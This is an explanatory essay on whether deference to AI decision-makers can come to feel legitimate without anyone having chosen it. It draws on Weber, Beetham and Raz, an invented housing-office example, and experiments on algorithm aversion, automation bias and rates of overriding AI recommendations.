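# Could deference to AI decision-makers come to feel legitimate before anyone chose it?

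## What does it mean for an authority to feel legitimate before anyone chose it?

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of power. People can ask whether a court, tax office or employer has the right to tell them what to do. Philosophers and sociologists have mostly asked this about states. Some now ask it about computer systems too, because these systems do work that officials and managers used to do, such as ranking what people read, filtering job applicants and sorting claims for benefits. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) considers this enough to say that AI systems "already govern".

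A computer system has algorithmic authority when people treat its output as settling what to believe or do. It can gain that authority without anyone having granted it, once someone has bought the system and people have spent a few years getting used to it. The people subject to it may come to think the arrangement is proper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes descriptive from normative legitimacy. A power has descriptive, or perceived, legitimacy when the people subject to it believe that its holders exercise it rightfully. It has normative legitimacy when its holders do exercise it rightfully, whatever anyone thinks. A power can have the first without the second. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the examples of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron, which the public considered good corporate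 citizens until their misconduct came out. An authority that "feels legitimate" has perceived legitimacy, and whether acceptance that nobody chose could also make it rightful is a separate, philosophical question.

### A housing office

In an invented example, a city housing office receives far more emergency applications than it has flats, and twelve caseworkers read the files and decide who comes first. The office renews its case-management software, and the new version includes an AI model that gives every application an urgency score. In the first year the score is only advice. The caseworkers read the file, glance at the score, and go against it in about one case in five. In the second year an update sorts the queue by score, and a caseworker who wants to move somebody up has to write a justification. By the fourth year five caseworkers have left without being replaced, and the remaining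 seven approve the ranking in batches. The override rate, meaning the share of a system's recommendations that the responsible human rejects, has fallen from 20 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Each letter to an applicant still has a caseworker's signature on it.

Parts of this resemble a real case. *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) describes an American county that lacked housing for more than a thousand people a year and wanted a better tool than its old questionnaire. An algorithm now scores homeless applicants, and staff put them on the wait-lists that match their scores. A worker who thinks a score misses how vulnerable someone is can run an alternative assessment based on the applicant's own answers. If that score also looks wrong, the worker can request priority for the applicant, though this rarely happens.

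"Rarely" is hard to interpret. The workers might think the scores are good, might have stopped asking themselves whether they are, or might have found the form tiresome.

### Four things that look the same from outside

Sometimes a caseworker uses software only as a tool. When she wants to know how many nights an applicant has spent in shelters, the software adds them up, but she still decides how to use the total and which applicant comes first.

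Deference is adopting another's judgment in place of one's own because of who or what gave it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority makes this more exact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz holds that an authority claims to give people *pre-emptive* reasons, which replace some of the reasons they already had. A teacher who sets homework expects pupils to do it because she said so, not to weigh her instruction against other considerations. The caseworker defers when she would have put the family with the sick child near the top, sees it at number thirty, and leaves it there because that is where the system put it. In practice, reliance can be hard to tell from deference, since a person can give a score so much weight that nothing else ever changes the decision. Deference can also be sensible. On Raz's view, an authority is justified, in the normal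 case, if following it helps people act on the reasons that already apply to them better than they would by deciding for themselves.

The applicant at number thirty may think the whole procedure is a disgrace and still go home and wait, because the city has only one housing office. Going along with a power without believing that it is rightful is called acquiescence. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) wrote of people who submit "from individual weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative".

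Or she may believe that the office is entitled to settle the order this way, even though the order has gone against her. Social psychologists mean something like this by legitimacy. *Social psychological perspectives on the legitimation of social inequality* (Costa-Lopes, Dovidio and colleagues, 2013) follows the psychologist Tom Tyler in defining it as the belief that a thing is "appropriate, proper, and just". Believing that a system is legitimate is different from believing that it is accurate. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine someone who would manage a friend's money far better than the friend does. The friend might admit this and still reasonably deny that it gives anyone the right to take over the account.

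All four people leave the ranking as it stands, so an observer could not tell them apart by reading a log of their decisions. They differ in how they respond to change. The tool-user drops the tool when a better one turns up, and the deferring caseworker stops deferring when she loses faith in the source. Acquiescence ends when refusal becomes possible, sometimes very fast. Beetham's *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) gives the example of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which were kept in place by the threat of Soviet invasion and fell once Gorbachev made clear that no invasion would come. Until then, an observer could infer very little about what people thought from their years of quiet.

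### Weber's three grounds

Weber wanted to explain why people obey reliably. He thought that habit, affection, ideals and material advantage all play a part, but that even together they are too weak to support a lasting system of command. Such a system normally also depends on people believing it is legitimate, and Weber classified systems of authority by the basis on which they claim legitimacy.

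Traditional authority rests on the sanctity of old custom, and people owe obedience to the chief whom custom has put in place. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet or a war hero, who has to keep supplying proof and tends to lose followers after a long period without success. Legal authority rests on a belief in rules and in the right of officeholders under those rules to give orders. People owe obedience to the impersonal system of rules, and only within the limits of the office.

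The housing office belongs under the last of these, legal authority. The applicant obeys the city, whose crest is on the letter, and may never learn that a model produced the ranking. Weber wrote that a legal norm may come about "by agreement or by imposition". To believe a rule is legal is to believe that it came through the proper channel, and the people under it need not have agreed to anything. On his account, then, it is unsurprising that an authority can feel legitimate to people who never chose it.

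Some recent writers think that AI strains Weber's scheme. *Will Power Return to the Clouds?* (2025) adds a "rational-technical" type of authority, which draws its perceived legitimacy from computational precision and claims of objectivity. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as an extension of the legal type. On this account, people implicitly transfer legitimacy to AI by adopting it for credit scoring, hiring or diagnosis, but without the accountability that Weber's officials faced. Only evidence about why people accept AI decisions can settle which account is right. If applicants accept the ranking because the city sent it, the software's legitimacy comes from the city, and a private landlord who bought the same software would get none. If they accept it because a computer produced it, the landlord's ranking would seem legitimate too.

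### Beetham's objection

The political theorist David Beetham thought that Weber's influence on the study of legitimacy had been "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that a power is legitimate because it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not because people believe it is legitimate. In his example, British people believed that a parliament should represent the vote, but their electoral system produced results that strayed further and further from the votes cast. On Beetham's account, the system was losing legitimacy before the public noticed, and without any change in what people believed. A social scientist who only asks people whether they believe in the system will miss this, and will be surprised when they protest.

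Weber's defenders can reply that beliefs have grounds, that the grounds lie in how a regime actually behaves, and that Weber studied them. Beetham had some sympathy with this. But he thought it still left out the parts of legitimacy that are not beliefs at all. Whether a power is lawful is for a court to determine. Consent, too, is something people do in public, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract, and it binds them even if they did it out of self-interest. (The two positions get mixed up easily. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief and credits the definition to Beetham, who wrote his book against it.)

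So Beetham has three dimensions where Weber has one belief. The table sets the fourth year of the housing office against them.

| Dimension of legitimacy | Beetham's name for the failure | The housing office in year four |
|---|---|---|
| The power conforms to established rules | Illegitimacy | The contract is lawful, and an authorised caseworker signs every letter |
| Beliefs that both sides share can justify the rules | Legitimacy deficit | Residents think that the neediest should come first and that like cases deserve like treatment; the ranking promises both |
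| Those subject to the power express consent to it | Delegitimation, when they withdraw consent | Nobody ever consented to the ranking, so there is nothing to withdraw |

An AI decision-maker can appear to do well on the first two rows, and that appearance is enough for perceived legitimacy, even though it may be wrong. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) warns that complex computational systems often obscure the rules they purport to apply, or apply rules they should not, and an applicant can't easily find out. On the second row, Stone and Mittelstadt think that automated systems benefit from an illusion of objectivity.

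The case becomes odd in the third row. Beetham denied that people consent to a power merely by not protesting against it, since coercion can also keep them quiet. But he allowed that some social orders had been "legitimate without being legitimated", meaning that they met the first two conditions without the consent of the people at the bottom. His examples are caste systems and serfdom, whose subjects were not considered qualified to consent. Residents of a modern city are considered qualified, so by their own society's conventions somebody ought to have asked them or their representatives.

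One could argue that an election already authorized the housing office's score, since residents voted for the council that runs the office. Stone and Mittelstadt partly agree. They argue that a power that is already legitimated does not need legitimation again merely because its holder buys a computer, but that it does when automation brings in a new party or changes what the power can do. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants before trial and gave its maker, Northpointe, an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. They are responding to the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who denies that AI creates any new need for legitimation, since it operates inside systems that were already coercive. In the housing office, the election argument seems good for the first year, when the score was advice, but rather weak by the fourth.

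Beetham also saw that established power tends to produce evidence in its own favour. Caseworkers who no longer assess files get worse at it, so the model then does better when compared with them. This can happen without anyone spreading propaganda. He thought that how a power began matters less over time, because people can come to accept rules that were imposed on them, and even rules that everyone agreed on can gradually lead to relations that nobody intended.

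### What counts as choosing

Here, choosing an authority means authorising it through an identifiable act in which people or their representatives grant a power, knowing what they are granting and able to refuse. This is stricter than Beetham's standard, which counts an oath of allegiance as consent in societies that treat it as such, even where there was no other lord to swear to. It is close to Stone and Mittelstadt's standard, which requires consent to be informed and the person to have a reasonable alternative. Not every resident has to sign. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, ask for representative communities with the standing to "consent, contest, or refuse", and a council could be one. An audit is not enough for authorisation. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) points out that an algorithmic system can be answerable, with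 its outputs logged and its performance checked, and still lack authorisation.

The housing office passed several points at which somebody could have chosen.

The council voted to approve the software contract and could have rejected it, but the paper in front of the councillors described a routine renewal and did not mention ranking. Governments commonly acquire such systems this way. Mulligan and Bamberger write in *Procurement as Policy* that agencies buy machine learning through ordinary procurement, so they and the public have little input into its design or even knowledge of it.

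When the vendor's engineers picked what the model should predict, they also decided what "urgent" means, and whether a pregnant woman in a hostel comes before a man leaving hospital with nowhere to go. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* reports a similar real decision, about how a sentencing tool should account for gender. The vendor seems to have used its own discretion, and there was no sign that the state had deliberated.

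Then an IT manager installed an overnight update that sorted the queue, and the caseworkers took it for a change of layout. Last, the finance department left posts empty to save salaries. Nobody at any meeting proposed that the model should decide. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which the human keeps the formal sign-off while judgment moves to whatever filters the records and drafts the decisions. Its precedent is the Shumishi of Tang China, court eunuchs who began as messengers, came to decide which papers the emperor saw first, and eventually had more power than the chancellor. This history makes the mechanism believable, but the paper's statistics don't measure it. They show that more capable and more digitised states had fewer publicly recorded AI failures from 2016 to 2024, which could be because their offices hid errors or because they made fewer.

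The applicants had no such moment. The form included a line saying that the office "may use automated tools", and they could not apply without signing it.

### Four questions in one

The title question therefore comes apart into smaller ones, and a yes to one does not bring a yes to the next.

Experiments can measure directly whether people defer to a machine, by giving them its advice and seeing how far their judgments move. Finding out whether they also think it right for the machine, or the office behind it, to settle the matter requires asking about fairness and entitlement, both of people who lost by a decision and of people who won. Testing whether time alone makes them think so requires a comparison that holds performance fixed. If the residents approve in year four of what they would have rejected in year one, the cause might be familiarity, but it might equally be four years of shorter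 queues.

The legal and philosophical literature is divided on whether people would resist AI authority. If they don't, they could lose influence a little at a time, as writers on gradual disempowerment fear. Abiri expects resistance, because social media worked well by the usual measures and the public still came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Stone and Mittelstadt expect the opposite, because people become more reluctant to reconsider an institution's legitimacy as it becomes part of daily life. Both could be right about different systems. A user whose post disappears knows that something has happened to her and roughly who did it, but an applicant whom an AI system ranks thirtieth has no idea that a caseworker would have ranked her twelfth.

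## How readily do people take advice from algorithms?

Psychologists study this kind of deference with the judge-advisor experiment, which has three steps. A participant first estimates something uncertain, such as how much the man in a photograph weighs. The experimenter then shows the participant a piece of advice, usually another number, and names its source. Finally the participant gives a second estimate, often with a prize for accuracy. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the participant moves:

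weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose that a caseworker in the housing office expects 40 emergency applications next week. The software predicts 60, and she changes her forecast to 50. She has moved 10 of the 20 applications that separated her from the software, so the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the software and 1 if she had copied it. (If her first guess had been 60 as well, the formula would divide by zero. If she had moved to 30 out of spite, it would give −0.5, which researchers usually round up to 0.)

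A weight of advice of 0.5 is a useful benchmark. If two people's errors are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance, σ², then a mixture that gives the other person's estimate a weight of w has an error variance of (w² + (1 − w)²)σ², which is smallest when w is 0.5. So someone who only wants to be right should average their own estimate with a randomly chosen adviser's. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people usually move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice. If the advice is the average of n people's estimates, its error variance drops to σ²/n and the best weight rises to n/(n + 1). A high weight of advice can then be sensible, since the best weight is nearly 1 for the average of a few hundred people.

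The caseworker's move to 50 also need not be deference. The figure of 60 might remind her that a hostel is closing next week, and it could do that whatever its source. To isolate the effect of the source, experimenters give everyone the same number but tell some participants that it came from people and others that it came from an algorithm. If those told it came from an algorithm move further, the difference is due to the label.

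### After seeing a model make mistakes

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies of forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that algorithms did better than people. Later reviews mostly agreed, but many people still preferred the human forecaster. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested one possible reason, that people forgive a person's mistakes more easily than a machine's.

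They did not use the judge-advisor method. In their first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real past students had done, using eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the paid forecasts, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. Others saw the model's forecasts and the right answers, others saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer earned a dollar.

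In all five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model was the better choice for every group. Its forecasts of student success correlated with the actual results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. When ranking American states by their number of airline passengers, participants made nearly twice as much error as the model. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and a human perform, 610 saw the model do better, and even they were among the least likely to choose it. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, a term that has come to mean any preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's.

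Part of the explanation seems to be that people expected far too much of the model. In the largest study, with 1,036 participants, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. It got six right, and human forecasters got about two. Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it in every study that tested this, whereas seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Disappointment can't be the whole explanation, because even participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a perfect answer bet on it less often after seeing it err (55 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of those who hadn't).

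Wounded pride can't be the whole explanation either, because the effect also appeared when people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. The effect varied in strength. In the smaller of the two airline studies, the drop was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model make better forecasts. Similar earlier experiments had also given weaker results, so the team ran the larger study, which showed a clear effect.

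### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues asked how people treat an algorithm when they know nothing about its record. They used the judge-advisor method, and in their main experiments the advice was the average of many earlier participants' answers. Because averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully describe the same number as coming from people or from an algorithm.

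| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart positions of ten songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight again, at a university | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

People gave more weight to advice every time it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, even when predicting whom a stranger would be attracted to. The researchers called this algorithm appreciation. When they described the dating experiment to 119 academics and offered money for accurate predictions, the academics on average expected participants to give more weight to the human advice.

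In a further experiment, 671 participants learned that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's from the estimates of 314 people. By the arithmetic above, the best weights are 0.5 for the person's advice and very nearly 1 for the algorithm's. Participants actually gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34. They showed "appreciation" for the algorithm in the sense that they gave its advice more weight than the person's, but they also underweighted it by much more.

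Expertise also mattered. The team gave forecasting questions, such as whether Britain would trigger its exit from the European Union by a certain date, to 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. An organisation that brings in a model may therefore face the most resistance, at least at first, from the staff who know the work best.

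### Why the two results are compatible

People often cite these two papers as opposites, but they tested different things. Logg and colleagues' participants never found out how accurate the algorithm had been. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, aversion appeared among participants who had found out. Those who hadn't were, like Logg's participants, quite willing to use the model, and either preferred it or were about evenly split, depending on the study.

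People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without any feedback and let 403 people choose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 per cent when it was their own. Apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore partly trust in one's own judgement.

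The part about feedback seems to me the most important in either paper for judging whether AI authority could become established unnoticed, because institutions often produce no feedback.

Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms when they can't see the errors or the algorithm itself, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. Errors are also hard to see in hiring, because nobody learns how the rejected candidates would have done. In the housing office, if the family at number thirty comes to harm while waiting, the caseworkers will hear about it, but they won't learn whether a human ranking would have done better overall. A model in that position could keep its initial good reputation for a long time, whether or not it deserved it.

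Errors are only one source of aversion to algorithms. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also list a desire for agency, moral or emotional distaste, a belief that some experts have knowledge that algorithms don't use, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well. They warn that officials who adopt algorithms "might face serious public resistance". They add that aversion is not a mistake when the human is better than the algorithm.

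Some of this aversion seems easy to remove. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a modest average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm worked best, with an average effect of 0.55. One of the approaches they consider most promising is telling people how many others found the algorithm useful. Telling people this doesn't make the algorithm more accurate, though the fact that others found it useful may be fair evidence of its accuracy. An office could use these methods to get its staff to accept an algorithm without ever asking them whether it should be given the job.

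### What the pooled experiments show

A meta-analysis pools many experiments by converting their results to a common scale. The usual scale here is Cohen's d, which is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses. A negative d means aversion to AI.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effect sizes from about 119,000 people and found an average of −0.15. Both averages are small. If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.21 means that a randomly drawn response to AI is more favourable than a randomly drawn response to a human about 44 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if people responded to both equally.

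The effect also varies widely around these averages. *Descriptive Statistics*, the analysis output for the review by Zehnle and colleagues, gives a plausible range for the effect in a new study of −1.20 to 0.78, or from strong aversion to strong appreciation. So knowing when people prefer each kind of adviser matters more than knowing the average.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human at the task and whether the task requires attention to them as individuals. They predicted that people would prefer AI to a human only where the AI seems more capable and personal attention seems unnecessary. To test this, they gathered 163 studies with 82,078 participants and had coders rate the decision contexts on both points. On average, people preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred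 humans in all other contexts (d = −0.50).

According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for forecasting sales and estimating a painting's age. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that they resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. On this account, people would resist a model that ranks homeless applicants, even if they thought it very capable, because they would want somebody to consider individual circumstances.

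One weakness is that the coders, not the participants, judged how capable the AI was. Their ratings could also be out of date, because the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* lists no article later than 2022, and AI may no longer seem inferior at some tasks where it did then. If the framework is right, better AI would turn aversion into appreciation for impersonal tasks, but people would still object to AI where they want personal treatment, unless they also came to believe that it can treat them as individuals.

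Responses to AI advice also depend heavily on which human the AI is compared with. *Descriptive Statistics* gives a d of −0.27 when the alternative to the AI is a human expert and 0.01 when it is a non-expert. Most of the human advisers in the experiments of Logg and colleagues were ordinary survey participants, and people who prefer an algorithm to a stranger's guess about another stranger's weight may not prefer an algorithm to a doctor.

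Both marketing reviews also found that people are more comfortable with AI that advises than with AI that acts. Zehnle and colleagues found an effect of d = −0.28 for systems with extensive autonomy and −0.05, indistinguishable from zero, for those with limited autonomy. Li and colleagues found that, with other features held constant, acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for AI that carries out a task than for AI that gives non-binding advice. An organisation that wanted to avoid objections would therefore do well to introduce its model as an adviser, as the housing office did in its first year. These experiments can't show whether its staff would have objected when the advice started to order the queue, because each participant judged a fixed arrangement, not one that changed in small steps. They also don't measure automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's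 output when other available information shows that it is wrong.

### Is the reluctance fading?

Aversion has shrunk in the published experiments. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. The change was clearest in people's views of AI's performance and competence, where the later average was 0.02, effectively zero. Feelings about AI also improved, from −0.60 to −0.17, but stayed negative. So people may come to believe that an AI is as competent as a human while still liking it less.

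Li and colleagues found that acceptance rose by 0.02 standard deviations a year, after controlling for the type of AI, task, participants and method. At that rate, it would rise by 0.2 over ten years, more than the average gap they found.

Neither review shows that people are getting used to algorithms, because neither followed the same people over time. They compared different experiments from different years. AI improved in those years, and people may have noticed. Researchers may also have moved on to tasks where AI does well. Li and colleagues controlled for whether participants saw the AI as more capable than humans, but only 21 of their 287 effect sizes came from studies where participants did, so improvement in AI could still explain much of what looks like habit. The distinction matters because people who accept AI because it has become better are responding to its quality, while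 acceptance that came only from AI having been around for a while would have grown just as much if the AI were bad.

*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, the university where Valenzuela works, says the decline has been especially marked since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The pooled studies are weak evidence for that, because the latest are from 2023 and the published breakdown groups everything from 2020 onwards into one period.

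The reviews are a poor guide to advice from language models for the same reason. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who classed 37 effect sizes as being about general-purpose AI, with ChatGPT as their example. People accepted general-purpose AI more readily than specialised AI, by 0.28 standard deviations. This might help explain why people ask the same chatbot about law, illness and money, though the category is broad and the number of effects is small.

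Language models also make deference harder to measure. The algorithms in the classic experiments supplied only a number, so participants who moved towards it had little to go on except its source. Someone who changes her forecast after reading a chatbot's three paragraphs of reasoning about seasonal demand may have deferred to the machine or found its argument convincing. An experimenter could separate the two by showing everyone the same paragraphs and changing only the name of the adviser. This would still miss the effects of a long conversation, in which the model's replies normally depend on what the participant writes.

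### From estimates to authority

People's stated preferences are an uncertain guide to what they do, and the reviews disagree about the direction of the error. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in a simple comparison, but after they controlled for other features of the studies, acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower in behaviour. Their definition of behavioural acceptance includes intentions, so it covers more than what people actually did. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly weaker aversion where researchers measured behaviour, but the difference could easily be chance.

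Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion shrinks as experiments come closer to real conditions, and they suspect that it is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Their separate tests support this only weakly, since field settings, real incentives and behavioural measures each made no significant difference. But aversion was about twice as strong when the same participants judged both an AI and a human (−0.38) as when different participants judged each (−0.19). An applicant to the housing office sees one ranking, without a caseworker's version next to it, so the weaker figure may be closer to her situation. However, only 21 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effect sizes came from the field, and only seven of Li and colleagues' 287 came from real-world settings.

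Even a perfectly realistic advice experiment would measure something narrower than authority. The participant who estimates a man's weight can ignore the algorithm and lose only some of her chance at a prize. There is a correct answer, and the algorithm may well be closer to it than she is, so she may adopt its estimate because she thinks it accurate, without thinking it legitimate. The business school participants staked a few dollars on the model in an experiment that took about 20 minutes, and no student's place depended on their choices.

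The weight of advice also doesn't measure acquiescence. A caseworker can give a score a weight of 0 in her own judgment and still process applications in the order of their scores. An applicant has even less choice. Nobody asks her for a first estimate of her place on the list, and she can't move only part of the way towards the place she is given.

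## When does taking advice turn into leaving the decision to the machine?

In the housing office's fourth year, the rules still name a caseworker as the decision-maker, and she can still move an applicant up the queue. She accepts the model's ranking in 199 cases out of 200. She may still be deciding, since someone who read every file carefully might agree with a very good model just as often. A careful caseworker would act differently from a careless one only when the model was wrong. If she would have approved a bad ranking as readily as a good one, the model is making the decision, even though the rules assign it to her.

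The office can't easily run that test, because nobody there knows which rankings are bad. Experimenters can, by giving people wrong advice on purpose.

### What people do with a wrong answer

Early research on automation bias, or following a machine against the evidence, dealt with cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students with the aid responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

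Experts do this too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

A language model supplies an argument along with its answer, which could make a mistake easier or harder to spot. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this in three experiments with 1,372 participants. Each participant answered seven puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. (In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.) Some participants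 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, if they wished. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0 per cent right when the experimenters had set it to answer correctly, and 31.5 per cent when they had set it to answer incorrectly. Participants who consulted it and got a wrong answer adopted that answer 79.8 per cent of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a limited task to a tool while continuing to reason,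 as someone does with a calculator.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates the surrender, because many people would have thought of the chatbot's wrong answer by themselves, and those who would have said ten cents anyway surrendered nothing. The fall from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure, but it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. They opened it on 52.8 per cent of the puzzles where it was set to be wrong. If the chatbot made no difference on the other puzzles, the fall on those where people opened it was 14.3/0.528, or about 27 percentage points.

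That is a large effect, but chatbot users still got about 51 per cent of all their puzzles right, slightly more than people working alone. They couldn't tell the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones. Current models seldom fail puzzles like these unless instructed to, so the experiment is evidence of how people treat an error, but not much evidence of how often they will meet one. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), the theory behind the experiment holds that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, which is far more than seven puzzles can support.

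Shaw and Nave also had no group that received the same wrong answers from a person, so it is hard to know whether participants were deferring to a machine or would have trusted any confident adviser.

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some read that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In experiments with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert.

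In the larger of those experiments, which was conducted with members of the public, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's stereotypes. The effect did not differ significantly between advice from the algorithm and advice from the expert. When they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find the pattern. They suspected that officials had become more careful after a recent national scandal over childcare benefits drew attention to discrimination by an algorithm.

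When a person does check a model's output, they correct some of its errors and miss others. A caseworker with a stereotype about young single men, for example, would question a score that was too high for one of them but accept one that was too low.

### From an hour in the laboratory to four years in an office

Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose by disagreeing with the machine, but in an office, disagreeing can take time and effort and put a career at risk.

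In *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025), Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Time pressure did not increase reliance on the chatbot in another of Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiments, in which some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those participants got fewer puzzles right than people without a time limit, but they consulted the chatbot slightly less and followed its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent, compared with 75). One possible reason is that consulting the chatbot used up some of the 30 seconds. In the housing office, the score is already on the screen and reading the file takes time, so a deadline there would probably make people rely more on the score.

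Showing the score from the start can itself influence the caseworker. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's findings, which some saw at the start and others saw only after recording a provisional reading. Those who recorded a reading first took no longer, but they agreed with the AI less, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Hiding the score until the caseworker has formed her own view would therefore give her more influence over the ranking without necessarily improving it.

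Since the second year, the caseworker has also had to write a justification for moving somebody up, whereas agreeing takes one click. A manager could defend the rule as a guard against favouritism, which is a real danger when officials hand out flats. But the rule also means that each time she disagrees, she has less time for other applicants.

She also has to think about blame. If a family comes to harm after she follows the model, she did what it recommended, but if she overrode it, the file contains a correct recommendation and her signed reasons for rejecting it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found something similar among 2,000 American adults who judged doctors as jurors might. Doctors lowered their risk of liability by accepting an AI's advice to provide standard care, but rejecting its advice to provide unusual care gave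 them no comparable protection.

A little arithmetic shows how strongly these pressures can combine. Let *q* be the caseworker's probability that the model is wrong about an applicant and she is right. Let *M* be the blame she expects for following a wrong score, *L* the blame for overriding a right one, and *c* the effort of writing the justification, all in the same units. If she cares only about her own position, she overrides when

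*qM* > (1 − *q*)*L* + *c*, that is, when *q* > (*L* + *c*)/(*L* + *M*).

If the caseworker would be blamed equally for wrongly overriding the model and wrongly following it, and has no form to fill in, she overrides whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure it is wrong. If wrongly overriding brings four times as much blame (*L* = 4, *M* = 1), she has to be more than 80 per cent sure. Adding a form that is half as unwelcome to her as the blame for wrongly following raises this threshold to 90 per cent. If the form is as unwelcome as that blame, the threshold reaches 100 per cent and she never overrides. Most caseworkers also care about the applicants, which would lower the threshold. But none of this depends on trusting the model, so a caseworker who thinks it is mediocre could still approve nearly all its recommendations, out of acquiescence rather than deference.

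A real system in Poland had an override rate like the invented one. From 2014, job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

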